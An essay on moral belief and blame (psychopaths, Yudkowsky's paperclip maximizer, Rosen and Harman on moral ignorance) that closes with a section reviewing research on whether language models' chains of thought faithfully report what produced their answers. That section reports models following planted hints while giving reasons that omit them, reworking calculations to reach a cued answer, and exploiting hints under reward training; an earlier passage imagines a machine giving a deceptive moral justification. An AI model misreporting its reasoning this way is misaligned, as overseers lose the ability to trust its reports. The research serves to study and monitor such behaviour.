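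The usual dilemmas may also test the wrong things. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything for the victim. When the researchers asked members of the public specifically about causing other people distress, those with more psychopathic traits did judge differently. Someone who sees little wrong in terrifying a neighbour may therefore have a false moral belief, even if he gives the usual answers to trolley problems.

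Few of these studies distinguish what a person thinks is wrong from what he knows others think is wrong. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one that does, in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found various acts acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits understand society's standards a little less well and have somewhat different standards of their own. But the participants were not convicted murderers, and someone who says "I find that acceptable" might be expressing a moral belief or just a lack of interest.

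So there is good evidence that most psychopaths know, at least roughly, which acts people consider wrong. There is also strong evidence, mainly from their crimes and lack of remorse, that they don't care. Whether they also believe the acts are wrong is still open. The answer may depend on how much someone has to care that an act is wrong before we say he believes it is, which we can't learn from the experiments.

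### Paperclips and pencils

Human amoralists at least grew up among people who taught them the word "wrong". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, has considered minds that have much less in common with us. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), he imagines one machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and another that wants only to make pencils.

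Suppose the two machines find an empty factory. They agree about every fact, including that it could make 50,000 paperclips or 20,000 pencils a day. They may still fight over the factory, but Yudkowsky thinks they don't disagree about anything, because "they are just different optimization processes". Two parties disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. The first machine is asking what would produce the most paperclips and the second is asking what would produce the most pencils, so both could be right.

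Yudkowsky was answering the philosopher Richard Chappell, who thought that Yudkowsky's account of morality made human disagreement impossible too. If Bob says that abortion is wrong and means that his own norms forbid it, Sally can hardly contradict him by consulting hers. Yudkowsky replied that Bob's morality is more like a calculation he hasn't finished, and whose result he can get wrong, than a list of his current opinions. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can experience, or never have heard a good argument that would change his mind. He may also believe he has left his Christian upbringing behind when it still affects how he weighs the considerations.

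On this account, Bob and Sally disagree if their calculations are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. Each expects that most people would come to agree with him or her after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. If they are wrong about this, they only think they are disagreeing. But Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave humans very similar brains, so we should assume that we share a morality unless we have strong evidence that we don't. He also thinks that people are too quick to demonize their opponents. He considers it extreme to tell another person "We have nothing to argue about", and would reserve that claim for paperclip maximizers.

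Yudkowsky extends the exemption to some psychopaths. But a psychopath still shares our morality if, knowing all the facts, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if someone told him that his ability to care was damaged.

A commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky says this only because he already cares about other people, and that a psychopath who cares about nobody has no obvious reason to take the pill. Yudkowsky answered that he was imagining damage rather than a complete absence of care, and that he would want to stay close to the rest of humanity. But another commenter asked whether someone who cared *more* than most people should take a pill to care less. Wanting to be like everyone else would give that person just as much reason to take it. This suggests that wanting to be like everyone else is the wrong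 reason to take either pill, and that the choice should depend on whether other people really deserve our concern.

### Using "should" for a goal of one's own

Suppose the paperclip maximizer speaks English and announces, "I should melt down this bridge." If it means that melting the bridge would make the most paperclips, its statement may well be true. If it means what we mean by "should", and believes that it morally ought to melt the bridge, it has a false moral belief. Yudkowsky suggests using a made-up word for the goals of another value system. Someone with that system would correctly believe that it was "frooter" than ours, which differs from believing that it was better.

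An engineer could find out which of these the machine means by telling it that there is a school bus on the bridge. A machine with a false moral belief would need to answer the objection that children would die. It might claim that their deaths matter less than the paperclips, or it might change its mind. A machine that means "makes the most paperclips" would agree that the bus is there and that people will call the deaths wrong, but it would consider the bus only as material for paperclips.

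Himmler, who claimed a moral right to kill in self-defence, was much more like the machine with a false moral belief than like a paperclip maximizer. His principles were monstrous, but he was arguing about what may be done to people, and he used ideas his victims would have recognised.

However, a machine's choice of words may not settle the matter. If it needs the engineer's help, it might say that the bridge is unsafe and that they have a duty to pull it down. This would be a good moral justification, but the engineer would learn as little from it about the machine's goals as a tenant learns about the landlord's goals from his story about the carpet.

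One objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that we don't translate moral words only by what people apply them to. R. M. Hare imagined a missionary on an island whose inhabitants use one of their words to praise people who collect a lot of scalps. The missionary would still translate it as "good", because the islanders use it to commend and to guide their choices. If so, the islanders and the missionary disagree about who is good, and perhaps the two machines disagree about what to do with the factory.

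This is a reasonable meaning of "disagree", and Yudkowsky allows that one could use the word that way. But two people who want the last seat on a train also disagree in this sense, and neither has made a mistake. To show that the paperclip maximizer is wrong about morality, we would need a standard that applies to it regardless of what it wants.

### Would a fully reasonable machine be moral?

Chappell thinks such a standard exists. In his comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he says morality consists of norms that all fully reasonable agents share. Human beings aren't fully reasonable, and Bob may be so stubborn that no argument will ever change his mind. Chappell says Bob can still be mistaken, whereas Yudkowsky's account seems to make Bob's mistake depend on what would persuade him.

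Another commenter replied that this only moves the problem to the meaning of "fully reasonable". If the phrase just means sharing our morality, then a brilliant pencil maximizer isn't fully reasonable, but it could invent its own word for a mind that values pencils. Chappell answered that he takes reasonableness as a basic idea that we can't define in other terms, rather than defining it as sharing our morality. He proposes that it entails certain moral norms.

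He also points out that we already judge minds by standards they may reject. Imagine a machine that expects whatever has happened least often in the past. It has seen the sun rise every morning, so it predicts that the sun won't rise tomorrow. When it is wrong, it becomes more confident, because on its own principles a long run of failures is a sign of coming success. We can't argue it out of this, but it is still unreasonable.

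This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a mind can't be mistaken if nothing would persuade it, but the comparison with morality is less convincing. The machine that expects the sun not to rise makes false predictions and will probably run its pencil factory badly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's point that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions but not at a choice of goals. A pencil maximizer that ignores morality can run an excellent factory. Even if Chappell is right that it ought to care about people, it may have failed to form a moral belief rather than formed a false one.

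Some moral realists, who hold that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, argue more boldly that a machine clever enough to take over the world would have to be very good at mathematics. Since we don't discover mathematical truths through our senses, they say, the machine would need a general ability to grasp truths by reasoning. They think this ability should also enable it to discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and that it would then stop pursuing paperclips.

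In support, they cite Derek Parfit's imagined man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt just as much and that Tuesday is only a name, yet his preference still seems irrational. If preferences can be irrational, a very rational machine might get rid of the irrational ones.

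The man knows all the relevant facts and isn't short of intelligence in the ordinary sense. More intelligence might only help him schedule his operations for Tuesdays. Ethics also differs from mathematics because a false morality can be consistent, while false mathematical beliefs tend to produce contradictions. A machine that only removed inconsistencies from its beliefs might therefore never reach the true morality.

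Even if the machine learned the moral truth, it would act on it only if it were motivated to. If Brink is right, the machine could know that melting down the bridge was wrong and do it anyway. Realists can answer that human wrongdoers who know better are not fully rational, and that a superintelligent machine might be. But nobody has shown that rationality includes caring about morality, and without that premise the machine might become an expert on ethics and keep making paperclips.

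### Are people paperclip maximizers to each other?

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith questions whether Yudkowsky is entitled to exempt human beings. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that value is fragile. He thinks a powerful AI that had almost the right goals but lacked one important human value might create a worthless future. For instance, an AI that didn't mind repetition might give everyone the same wonderful experience over and over forever.

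Carlsmith notes that some of his own friends would be happy with such a future. Others would accept a life of blissful illusion inside a machine, which Yudkowsky also counts as a disaster. If they would still hold these views after full reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are paperclip maximizers relative to him. Similarly, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree on most everyday questions, such as whether to give to charity. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

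Yudkowsky could say that these people would come to agree if they knew more and thought longer. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People have similar bodies, genes and brains, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for this to happen. Selfishness makes the problem worse, because if Bob most wants Bob to flourish and Sally most wants Sally to flourish, they could agree about every fact and still want different things. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure how far people would converge.

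Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would, and he doesn't conclude that most of us are paperclip maximizers. He is also wary of judging anyone by what they would do with the whole universe. This is sensible, because few moral disputes are about how best to use it. Two people may disagree about eternal bliss and still agree, on full reflection, that a landlord should return his tenants' deposits.

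But some wrongdoers might not agree even about ordinary cases. Suppose Himmler had learnt that the Jews were no threat to Germany, had heard every good argument against killing them, and had still seen nothing wrong with it. If his morality was whatever he would accept after full reflection, he was not mistaken about it, and the killing was wrong only by a standard he didn't share. On Chappell's view, he was mistaken even if nothing would have changed his mind. Most people who call Himmler's beliefs false probably mean something closer to Chappell's view, since they don't think they first need to know what would have changed his mind.

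## Whether a person's morality lies in what they believe or in what they care about

Even if Himmler sincerely believed that killing the Jews was right, few people would think any better of him for it. But when a nurse injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle, she also believes she is doing right, and most people wouldn't blame her. Philosophers disagree about whether a false moral belief can excuse a wrongdoer the way a false belief about what is in a bottle excuses the nurse.

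Philosophers usually ask whether wrongdoers who justify themselves are to blame, but their answers also depend on whether they think a person's morality lies in what he believes or in what he cares about. If a man who sincerely thinks his act is right is innocent, he is being judged by whether he lives up to his own moral beliefs. If he is guilty anyway, something else must count against him, most likely how little he cares about the people he hurts.

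### The argument that blame requires knowing wrongdoing

In 1997 the philosopher Michael Zimmerman published an argument that would excuse a great many wrongdoers, and Gideon Rosen later developed his own version. It starts from ordinary mistakes of fact. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. Anne seems to be to blame for poisoning Bill only if she is to blame for her mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains how the argument continues, which is roughly like this:

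1. A person who does wrong from ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. We can't choose our beliefs directly, so he is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from something he did or failed to do earlier, and he is to blame for that.
3. If he didn't know that this earlier conduct was wrong, he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for that further ignorance, which must have come from something earlier still.
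4. All of this is as true of ignorance about morality as it is of ignorance about other facts.
5. The chain has to stop somewhere. So a wrongdoer is to blame only if he knew that his act was wrong, or if his ignorance came from an earlier act that he knew was wrong.

Rosen applies this to a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient whose blood is type B. Double-checking the chart is standard practice, but she forgot, so she didn't knowingly skip it. If she knew she often forgot and chose not to ask a colleague to remind her, she may be to blame for that choice. If she had no reason to expect the lapse, Rosen thinks she is not to blame for anything.

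Rosen thinks a wrongdoer is to blame only if he also judged that he had most reason not to do the act, so blame always goes back to weakness of will. If Archelaus knew that murder was wrong but thought a throne was worth it, he was ignorant of how much morality matters, and this might excuse him too. Rosen adds that we can never be sure that anyone has acted against his better judgment, so we can never know that anyone is to blame. William FitzPatrick replies that we often do know this, which seems right at least about ourselves.

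Zimmerman holds that wrongdoers are to blame only if they are consciously thinking that their act is wrong when they do it. Critics object that people could then escape blame by thinking about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susan, who wants to fit in with her libertarian friends and talks herself into not paying her taxes, although their arguments don't convince her. She still believes she ought to pay but doesn't admit it to herself. It would be strange to call her innocent because she avoided noticing this belief.

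Another problem is that even ignorance of the facts is often no excuse. Harman, developing a point of Alexander Guerrero's, imagines that Alice thinks the powder in her spoon is just as likely to be cyanide as sugar, and stirs it into Bob's coffee anyway. Alice doesn't know that she is poisoning Bob, but we can blame her without asking how she came to be unsure. Similarly, someone who suspects that his act is wrong and does it anyway has no excuse. So the argument applies, at most, to people who positively believe that they are doing nothing wrong.

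### The ancient slaveholder

Rosen's best-known example of such a person is a Hittite lord who buys and sells people, makes them work without pay and separates families when it suits him. As Harman describes the case, slaves in the lord's world are captives taken in war, and nobody thinks they are naturally inferior. The lord knows that being a slave is awful and that he could have become one if a battle had gone differently. Harman's *Ethics Is Hard* adds that the lord thinks his captors would then have been entitled to keep him as a slave. So his belief applies to everyone in the same position, as a moral belief should, and it doesn't rest on a mistake about the facts.

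On Rosen's view, this man is to blame for keeping slaves only if he is to blame for not knowing that it is wrong. He is to blame for not knowing only if, at some point, he knowingly neglected to find out. But he has never refused to listen to an argument against slavery, because nobody has offered him one. He thinks about morality as much as most people do, and the question has never come up. Rosen concludes that he is innocent.

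Michele Moody-Adams is suspicious of this kind of innocence, pointing out that whole groups of people can fail to see that a practice is wrong because they benefit from it and don't want to see it. A slaveholder may avoid certain questions without noticing, and so never knowingly neglect anything. Harman finds it plausible that he is to blame for such ignorance, though she expects Rosen to reply that a belief is something that happens to a person rather than something he does.

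It is also hard to accept that nobody could have offered the lord an argument. If he had asked his slaves, they could have told him a good deal about what it was like to lose their children, even though they might not have called slavery wrong and might have kept slaves themselves if they had won the war.

Many real slaveholders were therefore probably less innocent than the ones Rosen describes. But some may have been just like them, with no doubts to suppress.

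### Concern de re and concern de dicto

Harman and Nomy Arpaly deny that ignorance excuses even this man. They distinguish two ways of caring about morality. Concern de dicto is wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Concern de re is caring about the things that make acts right or wrong, such as another person's pain, whether or not one thinks of them as moral considerations.

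Most decent people have both kinds of concern, which usually lead to the same acts. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, separates them by imagining two women, Diana and Deirdre, who have always behaved well. A clever teacher then convinces both that morality requires something they have rightly refused to do, such as informing on a neighbour who is hiding refugees. Diana, whose concern is de dicto, goes to the police, while Deirdre, whose concern is de re, says "screw morality" and keeps the secret.

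Arpaly thinks that people deserve blame when they act from too little concern de re, meaning concern for the things that in fact matter morally. Harman agrees, and applies the same standard to moral beliefs. Believing that an act is wrong because it hurts someone is itself a way of caring about the hurt. So a slaveholder who knows exactly what slavery does to people and still sees nothing wrong with it already cares too little about them. In Harman's view, he is to blame for both the belief and the slaveholding because each shows this lack of concern, not because he is to blame for the other.

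This also lets Harman explain why Anne is innocent. Anne doesn't know that she is doing wrong, but she also doesn't know that she is giving Bill poison. Rosen assumes that her moral ignorance excuses her, but her ignorance of the poison is enough. The slaveholder has only moral ignorance, since he knows that he is enslaving people. So even if Anne is innocent, her case gives us no reason to think that he is. This is Harman's best argument. It removes the main reason for thinking that moral ignorance must excuse, though it doesn't prove that it never does.

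Harman uses examples to argue that moral ignorance doesn't excuse. In one, a member of a Mafia family kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. He has thought about morality a reasonable amount, and he knows that outsiders consider the killing wrong. He thinks they have fallen for the sentimental idea that everyone must love everyone, and that a man's duty is to look after his own. Harman thinks he is clearly to blame, and most people would probably agree. But anyone who has accepted Rosen's argument will already distrust such reactions.

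Harman accepts that the Mafia man was unlucky in his family, but thinks that a person can be to blame partly because of bad luck. If two people drive home after one glass of wine too many and a child runs in front of only one of them, only that driver is to blame for a death. In the same way, she says, some people have the bad luck to become bad people.

Critics think this makes blame unfair, because it falls on people who had no reasonable chance to do better. Matthew Talbert replies that it isn't unfair to blame someone who knowingly and deliberately hurts us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two sides mean different things by responsibility. Holding a person accountable for an act depends on whether we could reasonably have expected him to avoid it, while attributing the act to him depends only on whether it expresses what he is like. So Rosen could be right that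 the slaveholder doesn't deserve punishment. Harman could also be right that owning slaves shows how little he cares about other people, and only her claim bears on where his morality lies.

### Does Huck deserve credit?

Arpaly's main argument concerns Huck Finn, who protects Jim while believing that he ought to turn him in. Bennett attributes this to sympathy. Arpaly, in *On Being "Blameless Among One's Contemporaries"*, suggests that Huck has gradually come to see that Jim is a person like himself and his friends. Huck never concludes from this that he ought to help Jim. But if Jim's humanity moves Huck, he acts for the reason that makes helping Jim right, and Arpaly thinks he deserves esteem for it.

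She then compares Huck's moral mistake with mistakes of fact, which can take away blame or credit. Eve doesn't deserve blame if she gives Sasha poison that she believes is vitamins, or credit if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison. If moral mistakes worked the same way, Huck's belief that he was doing wrong would take away his credit. Arpaly thinks he does deserve credit, so she concludes that moral mistakes work differently and that a sincere Nazi's moral beliefs don't excuse him.

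Zimmerman would not give Huck any credit and thinks Huck is to blame, because he did what he believed was wrong. Paulina Sliwa doesn't go that far, but she thinks we praise people only for doing the right thing intentionally, and that Huck can't do this without knowing which act is right.

The case for excusing the slaveholder rested on a comparison with mistakes of fact, which affect praise and blame alike. Someone who credits Huck but excuses the slaveholder, on the grounds that praise and blame follow different rules, gives up that comparison and needs another reason to excuse him.

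In a less dramatic example from Arpaly, Ted was brought up to believe that drinking, gambling and sex outside marriage are immoral. He does all three, and concludes that he must not be "a moral kinda guy". But he cares whether people are miserable. When his friend Clarissa is in a crisis, he buys her a drink so that she will relax and talk about it, and feels a little guilty about the alcohol. It would be odd to deny Ted moral credit for his kindness because he has the wrong view of alcohol.

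Harman agrees that Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim, but she also blames him for believing that he ought to turn Jim in. She thinks he would not believe this if he cared about Jim's humanity as much as he should. That seems harsh on a boy who has never heard anyone say otherwise. Harman also assumes that anyone who cared enough would get the answer right, which Arpaly doubts. Arpaly compares moral mistakes to mistakes in calculus, which students make even when they badly want to pass. She writes in *Moral Worth* that nobody is a worse person merely because of a cognitive shortcoming.

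### Could the wrongdoer have known better?

Some philosophers look for an answer between Rosen's and Harman's. FitzPatrick's example is Mr. Potter, a powerful businessman who thinks his ruthless practices are "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick agrees with Rosen that Potter is to blame only if he is to blame for his ignorance. But he thinks Potter can be to blame for his ignorance without having knowingly neglected anything. It is enough that Potter was arrogant, lazy or incurious, and that he could reasonably have been expected to learn better, given his abilities and opportunities.

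Neil Levy replies that Potter doesn't see himself as arrogant. Potter thinks his critics aren't worth listening to, so from his own point of view he has no reason to listen, and Levy thinks it is unreasonable to expect him to. This reply awkwardly implies that the more arrogant a man is, the better his excuse.

Harman has the opposite complaint, that FitzPatrick makes ethics look too easy. She describes a businessman whose brother calls his methods ruthless. This bothers him, so he discusses it at length with his brother and others. He decides that economic progress always has casualties and that he serves everyone best by maximising profits. He is still wrong, but he has been neither lazy nor incurious, so if he is to blame, it can't be because he failed to think.

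Maria Alvarez and Clayton Littlejohn argued in 2017 that factual and moral mistakes differ in what we demand of the person who makes them. A nurse who has carefully checked the label is usually not to blame for a mistake about the drug. But we demand more than careful thought when it comes to moral beliefs, so a man who has thought carefully and decided that he may own people has still fallen short. This explains why we treat the two kinds of mistake differently, although Rosen would want to know why the standard for moral beliefs should be so much higher.

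Others have questioned whether we have to choose between full blame and none. Elinor Mason distinguishes ordinary blame, which expects the wrongdoer to recognise what he did, from a more detached kind. Ordinary blame makes little sense when someone's morality is so far from ours that he can't understand the complaint, but we can still blame him in the detached way. Sliwa has argued that excuses come in degrees, so moral ignorance can reduce a person's blame without removing it. This fits how most of us would treat a slaveholder's son who had never met anyone opposed to slavery.

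Zimmerman defended the original argument again in his book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility* (2022). His view is consistent, but a reader who can't believe that Huck is to blame has good reason to think that one of the argument's premises is false.

### Caring too much about something else

If Harman is right, anyone who does wrong knowing what they are doing, but believing it is permissible, cares too little about whatever makes it wrong. Miller tries to show in *Can Morally Ignorant Agents Care Enough?* that this doesn't follow, even if blame depends entirely on concern.

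Miller first considers an example from Jan Willem Wieland. Cleo keeps two slaves, feels sympathy for them and has seriously tried to work out whether slavery is wrong. Because of her limited surroundings, she concludes that it isn't. Wieland thinks Cleo shows good will. Miller answers that she may care about her slaves only as much as people care about a pet, which is not enough to show good will.

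His own example is Clark, who works at a bottling plant. A machine breaks down through no fault of Clark's, and he fixes it. Nobody will find out unless he reports it, and his bad-tempered manager will probably cut his overtime if he does. Without the overtime, Clark can't afford dental treatment for his two children, who have toothache. But he believes that people must always be forthcoming with the truth, whatever the consequences. He agonises over it, tells the manager and loses the overtime.

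Miller assumes that Clark should have kept quiet, and imagines another father, Mark, who does keep quiet in a similar position. Both men love their children as much as anyone does. The only difference is that Mark cares less about telling the truth. So Clark's mistake comes from too much concern for honesty, not from too little concern for his children.

One could object that a father who puts honesty above his children's pain thereby cares too little about their pain. But suppose a woman who gives much of her time and money to the poor buys a knick-knack for a friend instead of buying a meal for the starving person she saw on her way into the shop. Miller thinks it is more natural to say that she cares too much about pleasing her friends than too little about the poor. He seems right about Clark at least, and if so, we can't always infer a lack of concern from a false moral belief.

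Clark gives too much weight to honesty, which does matter morally. The slaveholder can't easily defend himself in the same way, because what he most obviously cares about too much is having other people do his work, which doesn't have that moral importance.

### When the belief comes from a person's culture

If morality lies mainly in what people care about, a false moral belief may reveal little about a person, and a true one may do him no credit. Ted is wrong about drink and Huck is wrong about slavery, but both treat their friends well. Harman describes two men who campaign against same-sex marriage. Kurt sincerely believes that homosexuality is wrong. Louis thinks same-sex couples should be able to marry, but he campaigns because it pays well. His true belief makes no difference to how he treats these couples. Harman thinks the couples may resent Kurt even more than Louis, because Kurt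 also looks down on their relationships. Others might think Louis is worse, but nobody would admire him for his true belief.

This view is hardest to apply to people who learnt a false morality from everyone around them. Arpaly's example is the belief, once nearly universal in many places, that masturbation is a serious wrong. Kant considered it even worse than suicide. Most people had nothing to gain from this belief and held it because they had learnt it as children and never heard anyone question it. But it led to a good deal of cruelty to children.

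Imagine a father in 1780 who ties his son's hands to the bed every night. He does it only because he thinks the boy is doing something terrible and that a father has a duty to stop it. He isn't worried about the boy's health. The boy cries, and the father sits outside the door and hates every minute.

Rosen would say that this father is innocent. Harman would say that he is to blame, because he knows how much he is hurting his son and doesn't see that it is wrong. On Arpaly's view, his ignorance is no excuse in itself, so we need to ask how much he cares about his son's pain. He isn't like Deirdre, who would have untied the boy without worrying about whether it was right, but he isn't callous either. If a priest he trusted told him that masturbation was harmless, he would probably untie the boy at once and be relieved. A callous father would soon find another reason to tie his son up. So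 we can infer from this father's false belief when he lived, but very little about his character.

A person's reaction to new evidence can also show whether he still holds a belief only because of his culture. Arpaly describes Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming community where he never discusses science or philosophy with a woman or reads a book by one. He concludes that women are worse at abstract thinking, which is an honest mistake. He then goes to a university and meets women professors. If he still holds the belief after a year or two there, he can no longer blame his upbringing. Solomon's belief is about women's abilities, not morality, but the same test works for a moral belief if the person meets people who challenge it.

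The slaveholder, like the father, got his belief from his culture, but the father believes that he *must* tie his son's hands, whereas the slaveholder believes only that he *may* keep slaves. His culture explains why his conscience doesn't stop him, but not why he wants slaves in the first place, or why their work matters more to him than their misery. Two slaveholders could agree that it is permissible to sell a mother away from her children. One might sell her because the price is good, while the other refuses because she begs him not to. The second cares about her too little, since he keeps her as a slave, but he cares more than the first does. We couldn't have learnt this from their moral beliefs, which are the same.

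Many people feel that we shouldn't judge even the first lord by modern standards. They may think this is because he didn't know any better, but Arpaly has another explanation. She describes Vera, a vegan who thinks that most of her friends know they shouldn't eat meat and do it because they like the taste. Yet Vera isn't angry with them. Arpaly suggests that blame may be comparative, so that people deserve it only for being worse than those around them, or that we may just find it hard to get angry about what we expect everyone to do.

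If the second reason is right, our mild feelings about the slaveholder are poor evidence that he was innocent. Arpaly has noticed that people who are unsure whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing become less inclined to think it does when they hear a vivid description of the wrong. A reader who feels little about an ancient lord who "separated families" might feel differently after reading about the morning he sold a six-year-old and what her mother did when the cart left.

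## Whether an AI system's stated reasons produced its behaviour

Researchers can test the reasons that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, gives for its answers. They can ask it the same question hundreds of times, change one detail, and see whether its answer and its stated reasons change together. Nobody can replay the bookkeeper's decision with a higher salary to find out whether low pay was why she took the money.

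Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. A chain of thought can be relevant and persuasive without being faithful. Similarly, a man who vacuums early out of spite can truthfully tell his neighbour that he is busy later, even though that isn't why he is vacuuming early.

### How a written reason can play no part in the answer

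A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It chooses each one by passing all the text so far through its network, including the question and any reasoning it has already written. If the model multiplies two long numbers by writing out the steps, it uses those steps to get the product. But the question is still part of its input, and for an easier problem the model may be able to get the answer from the question alone. It may then favour one answer before it has written any reasoning, and the reasoning may end in that answer without having produced it.

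Training doesn't necessarily discourage this, because developers often reward a model for a correct answer regardless of the reasoning before it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was rewarded for solving arithmetic problems with hints attached. Since 75% of the hints were correct, the model could get about 75% of the answers right by copying them. As training went on, it followed the wrong hints more often but seldom mentioned any hint in its reasoning.

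### The hint test

Researchers usually test whether reasoning is faithful in four steps:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Suppose the question is which of four planets has the shortest day, and the model correctly picks Jupiter.
2. They ask the same question again in a new conversation, but add a cue that favours another option, such as a note that an expert thinks the answer is Mars.
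3. They check whether the model now picks Mars.
4. If it does, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the expert.

Suppose the model switches its answer to Mars, and its stated reasoning is that Mars is small and small planets spin quickly, with no mention of the expert. The test counts this reasoning as unfaithful. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so careful researchers also measure how often it picks Mars without the cue.

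The test goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they found that models rationalized answers that a biasing cue had influenced and didn't acknowledge the cue.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the test to reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before they answer. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the team tried six kinds of hint, and the models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases. Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

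The newest results are from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026). Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 graduate-level questions each. The simple cue was a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. Each model had answered its questions correctly in at least two of four attempts, so it was unlikely to follow the cue merely because it couldn't work out the answer.

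All eleven models chose the wrong answer more often with the tag than without it, and they often failed to acknowledge the tag. Dhoot and colleagues measured this by taking the share of questions on which a model followed the tag without acknowledging it, then subtracting the share on which it chose the same wrong answer without the tag. The difference was only 3 percentage points for two of the models, but 38 for GPT-5.5, or about 23 of its 60 questions.

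They also studied OLMo-3, a model whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. After the stage in which it learnt to imitate example responses, the model followed the cue on 19% of questions and failed to acknowledge it in 43% of those cases. It often described the conflict openly. In one response it calculated that the answer was C, noticed that the tag gave B, and chose B, writing "but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed the cue on fewer questions (15%) but failed to acknowledge it in a larger share of those cases (57%). It also tended to rework its calculation until it arrived at the tagged answer. This looks much more like rationalization, but the result comes from one family of models.

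### Signs of the answer before the reasoning

The hint test compares a model's input with its output. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for signs of rationalization inside the model. They used three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) and four sets of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each hint was an expert's opinion, a tag, or an answer that the model appeared to have given already.

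They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "resistant" if it kept its original answer, and "aligned" if it would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They then trained a probe to predict whether a response would be motivated. A probe is a separate program that learns to make predictions from a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. This one used only the activations from just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. For the expert and tag hints, they left out responses that mentioned the hint.

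On questions that weren't in its training data, the probe scored a motivated response higher than one that wasn't 65% to 82% of the time, a measure called AUC. Random guessing would give 50%.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, this probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer, even though it never mentions the hint.

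These results make it likely that the hint often influenced the outcome before the model gave any reasons, but they don't show that the model had already decided. A model that is unsure of its answer is probably more likely to switch, so the probe may partly be detecting uncertainty. In the same way, a pollster might predict fairly well which voters will take a friend's advice before they have made up their minds. Mirtaheri and Belkin also don't know which features of the activations their probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the switch.

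Motivated reasoning can be faithful. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, use the term as psychologists do, for reasoning that works towards a desired conclusion by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest. They note that a chain of thought could record such reasoning accurately. They also found that training a model towards a goal that conflicts with written principles increased reasoning that bends those principles to fit the goal.

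### Models that know the answer first

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied rationalization that they had deliberately induced. They gave models a question and a finished answer, and asked them to write reasoning that led from one to the other. Developers do this to produce training material, because they have plenty of good answers but few written derivations. Since these models had the answer from the start, we can't infer from the results how often models rationalize when they have to find the answer themselves.

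The results do show how a fixed conclusion affects the reasoning that leads up to it. Peng and colleagues measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning. They also measured how much easier it was to predict each next word of the reasoning when the answer was given. For instance, if eight words are equally likely without the answer and only four are equally likely with it, the answer removes one bit of uncertainty.

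The researchers then told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer, but the answer had more influence on each next word. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, and compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on people who try to suppress a thought. So reasoning that looks independent of its conclusion may depend on it heavily. Asking the model to draft an abstract outline of the steps first worked better than telling it to hide the answer.

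### Leaving out a cue and inventing a reason

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025). Any explanation in words must leave out most of what goes on in a network. People's explanations are incomplete too. A doctor who says she prescribed a drug for a patient's blood pressure may not mention the article that reminded her of the drug that morning, but her explanation is still true.

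To test this, they had models answer each question 128 times and estimated how often at least one response in a group would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this happened in close to 90% of groups of 16 for one small model, gemma-3-4b, but in fewer than 50% for two others. When the hint was a tag or a pattern of black squares, adding more responses made little difference for any of the three. So gemma-3-4b may have left out the professor's opinion mainly because it was selective about what to include, but this explanation doesn't fit the other hints well. Even where it does fit, someone who asks a question only once may get a response that doesn't mention the professor.

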